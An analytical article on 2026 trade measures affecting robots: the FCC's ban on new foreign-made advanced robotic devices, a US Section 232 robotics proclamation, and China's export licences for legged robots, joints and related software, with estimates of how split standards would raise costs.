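On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the US government judges a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. A group of security agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC a formal determination the day before, and the law requires the FCC to act on such determinations.

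The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids, robot dogs and autonomous warehouse vehicles. To qualify, they must be able to move and navigate on land and meet other conditions, according to CAICT's *United States*. The notice from the FCC (2026) identifies the equipment by where it is produced, not by company, so a humanoid that an American firm builds in South Korea is also on the list.

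The determination's two reasons are that dependence on foreign robots could let another country disrupt the American economy, and that a connected robot could be used to spy on people or be controlled by someone else. A robot could pass every safety test in SJ/T or ISO standards and still raise both concerns.

The ban has large exemptions, which the FCC sets out in a fact sheet:

- Companies can go on importing and selling models that the FCC has already authorized.
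- Owners can keep using robots they have bought.
- Purchases by the federal government are unaffected.
- The Department of War can approve a device or a class of devices.

Makers can also update the software of authorized models, and change the hardware within limits, until at least 1 January 2029, according to the law firm Han Kun's *准入式贸易管控* (2026). These exemptions will lose value quickly if EngineAI's founder is right that a humanoid stays competitive for only a year or two, because the models authorized before July 2026 will be old by 2028.

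The rule formally treats allies and China alike, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that lawyers and companies widely understand it to target China. Tao, Chi and Ma (2026), in *China vows to protect firms after US robot, inverter import bans*, report that Reuters expected many non-Chinese suppliers to get exemptions, as they had for drones and routers. Conventus Law reports that approvals for robots, unlike those for routers, have no end date. Applicants must disclose a great deal about their investors, supply chain and factories, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. A Japanese or Korean maker could probably accept these disclosures, but Unitree has little chance of approval because the Pentagon lists it among firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

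Unlike its entry for drones, the FCC's entry for robots does not name critical components. American robot makers therefore appear free under this rule to keep buying Chinese joints and hands.

China's foreign ministry said the ban would hurt American companies and consumers. Tao and colleagues report that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expected little overall effect, because Chinese makers had anticipated the ban and many were already looking to Europe. Kangyuxiao Li of Morningstar told AP that Chinese firms had lost an important future market but would keep growing through domestic sales and other exports. American software developers may be the first to suffer. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) points out that they rely heavily on Chinese robots, and they will have to use older models or pay more for alternatives.

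### Are tariffs next?

President Trump went further on 28 October with a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (The White House, 2026). It followed an investigation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. It covers imports from every country, and the White House says the United States relies on imports for most of its factory robots (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*).

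Trump's directive on robotics imports sets no tariff for now. The commerce secretary and the trade representative have 180 days, until about 26 April 2027, to negotiate with trading partners and report back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). If the talks disappoint, Trump may impose tariffs or quotas, or create incentives to invest in American factories, according to 第一财经's *特朗普下令美国贸易代表就机器人和机械进口寻求谈判* (2026). The robotics investigation was the third of its kind in about three months to end in talks, after those on wind turbines and commercial aircraft.

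Brendan Schulman of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics took the announcement as a strong sign that the government would back a domestic supply chain, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). Bob Little, a former robotics strategist at Novanta, worried more about parts, because the United States makes too few sensors, actuators and precision gears.

A tariff on parts might not change much. By Morgan Stanley's figures, a 25% tariff would raise the price of a Chinese set of actuators from $22,000 to $27,500, still less than half the $58,000 price elsewhere. The tariff would have to exceed 160% to make the two prices equal.

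### What needs a Chinese export licence?

On 30 November, China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced licences for certain legged robots and related items, in Announcement No. 63 (2026). The rule takes effect on 29 December. A complete robot needs a licence if it meets any one of these thresholds:

| Feature | Legged robots | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
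| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works reliably in heat or cold | At 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Two-way radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A note under the list exempts robots with one or two legs unless they can be joined together into a controlled machine, which TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) also reports. An ordinary two-legged humanoid is therefore outside the hardware rule even if it weighs 100 kg, and so is a humanoid on a plain wheeled base, because it has no legs. Modern Robotics & A.I., which had not seen the full list, reported that Unitree's R1 fell outside the rule because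 it was light, but the R1 would have been exempt even at three times the weight.

The rule for integrated joints is also narrow. A joint needs a licence only if its maximum torque is above 200 newton-metres, it produces more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its weight, and its maker designed it specifically for a robot on the controlled list. A 2.5 kg joint that produces 260 newton-metres exceeds both numerical limits, at 104 newton-metres per kilogram, but a 3 kg joint with the same torque exceeds only the first. Even the lighter joint needs no licence if its maker designed it for an exempt two-legged humanoid. On a plain reading, the rule therefore doesn't cover joints made for Tesla's Optimus, though officials may interpret it more broadly.

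Software and technology are where humanoid makers should worry. These rules cover items designed for legged robots of every type, so the exemption for two-legged hardware does not help:

- The software includes operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models.
- The technology includes the design of arms, dexterous hands, flexible joints and touch or vision sensors, along with motion control, navigation and the coordination of several robots.

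A Chinese supplier could therefore ship a finished hand to a foreign customer without a licence but might need one to send the drawings or help redesign the fingers. For a company like Tesla, which wants custom parts, the drawings and design help may matter more. Of the technologies on the list, the announcement exempts only motion-control technology for basic research. It leaves open whether the operating system inside an exempt humanoid needs its own licence, which could affect almost every Chinese exporter.

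The commerce ministry said the items had military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). It promised to approve applications that met the requirements and said it had told some trading partners beforehand. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Ars Technica suggested the rule might be a response to recent American restrictions, but that neither Ars Technica nor CNBC quoted anyone in Beijing who said so.

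Unitree's shares fell by more than 8% in early trading the next day, and UBTECH's by more than 3%. *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026) also reported the fall in Unitree's shares. Chinese markets were falling generally, so the licences can explain only part of these drops. The licences could still hurt Unitree, because it sells robot dogs as well as humanoids, and a four-legged robot that can climb a 30 cm step now needs a licence.

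Joints and hands came under export licensing exactly two weeks after China standardized them, but the licences cover only some powerful joints and, for hands, only the technology. Different ministries issued the two sets of rules, no published document links them, and the dates alone are not evidence of a common plan.

The standards and trade controls could still affect each other. An exporter whose product comes close to a limit has to declare its exact measurements, and customs officers can hold the goods if they doubt the figures. A common test for joint torque, which SJ/T 12356 is meant to supply, would make those declarations easier to trust.

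### One set of rules or two?

If Chinese rules became the default outside the United States, parts makers everywhere else could build for one large market. If markets split, they would have to choose a side or make everything twice. Suppose the world would otherwise use one joint design. At the 15% learning rate used earlier, a split would raise the cost of each joint roughly as follows:

| How output splits between two designs | Extra cost in the larger market | Extra cost in the smaller market |
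|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 5% | 46% |
| 60% and 40% | 13% | 24% |

These figures are close to a worst case, because they assume the two joints share no parts and neither side learns from the other. But a split always costs the smaller market more, and on current output that would be the American one. Chinese makers' costs would rise relatively little, which may weaken their interest in compromise. Tesla could change this if it ever built a million robots a year.

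Separate tests also add to exporters' costs. If approval for another market cost $200,000 per model, a maker that sold 50 robots there would pay $4,000 per robot, while one that sold 5,000 would pay $40. Different rules in each market would therefore favour large exporters such as AgiBot over small ones, in both Europe and China.

Chinese standards could become the default abroad mainly because of the price and volume of Chinese products. The American ban also gives Chinese makers more reason to sell elsewhere. Many Southeast Asian countries have no humanoid industry to protect, and their buyers could save money by accepting Chinese test reports. But Europe has its own safety law, Japan and South Korea have strong parts makers, and the Chinese joint standard may not be detailed enough to make parts interchangeable. China's licences are a further obstacle, because a German company that designed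 its robot around Chinese-made hands would risk its supplier one day needing permission to help fix them.

Cooperation on testing is also declining. In August, Chinese certification bodies stopped using American ones for follow-up factory inspections under China's compulsory product certification scheme, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government bulletin. The scheme is much broader than robots, but the change shows how a trade dispute can make the same inspection more expensive.

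The global market is unlikely to split cleanly into two blocs, though. The United States will probably keep its market separate, mainly through rules about where robots come from. Elsewhere, the same humanoid could have a Chinese wrist connector, pass an ISO safety test and carry a European CE mark. Chinese conventions would then spread furthest in parts and training data, where buyers care most about price and compatibility, and least in safety, where governments want a say.

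A European factory that bought robots built to the Chinese standards would have a wide choice of cheap robots and spare parts but would be more exposed to decisions in Beijing. If it also bought American humanoids, it might need a second stock of robot hands and a second set of training data. Suppliers in Japan and South Korea could sell to both sides, and a Korean maker with American approval might do very well in the American market, which its Chinese rivals can't enter. Before signing, a careful buyer would ask for the connector drawings and a few years' supply of spare joints, because a common standard helps little if no nearby supplier makes the part.
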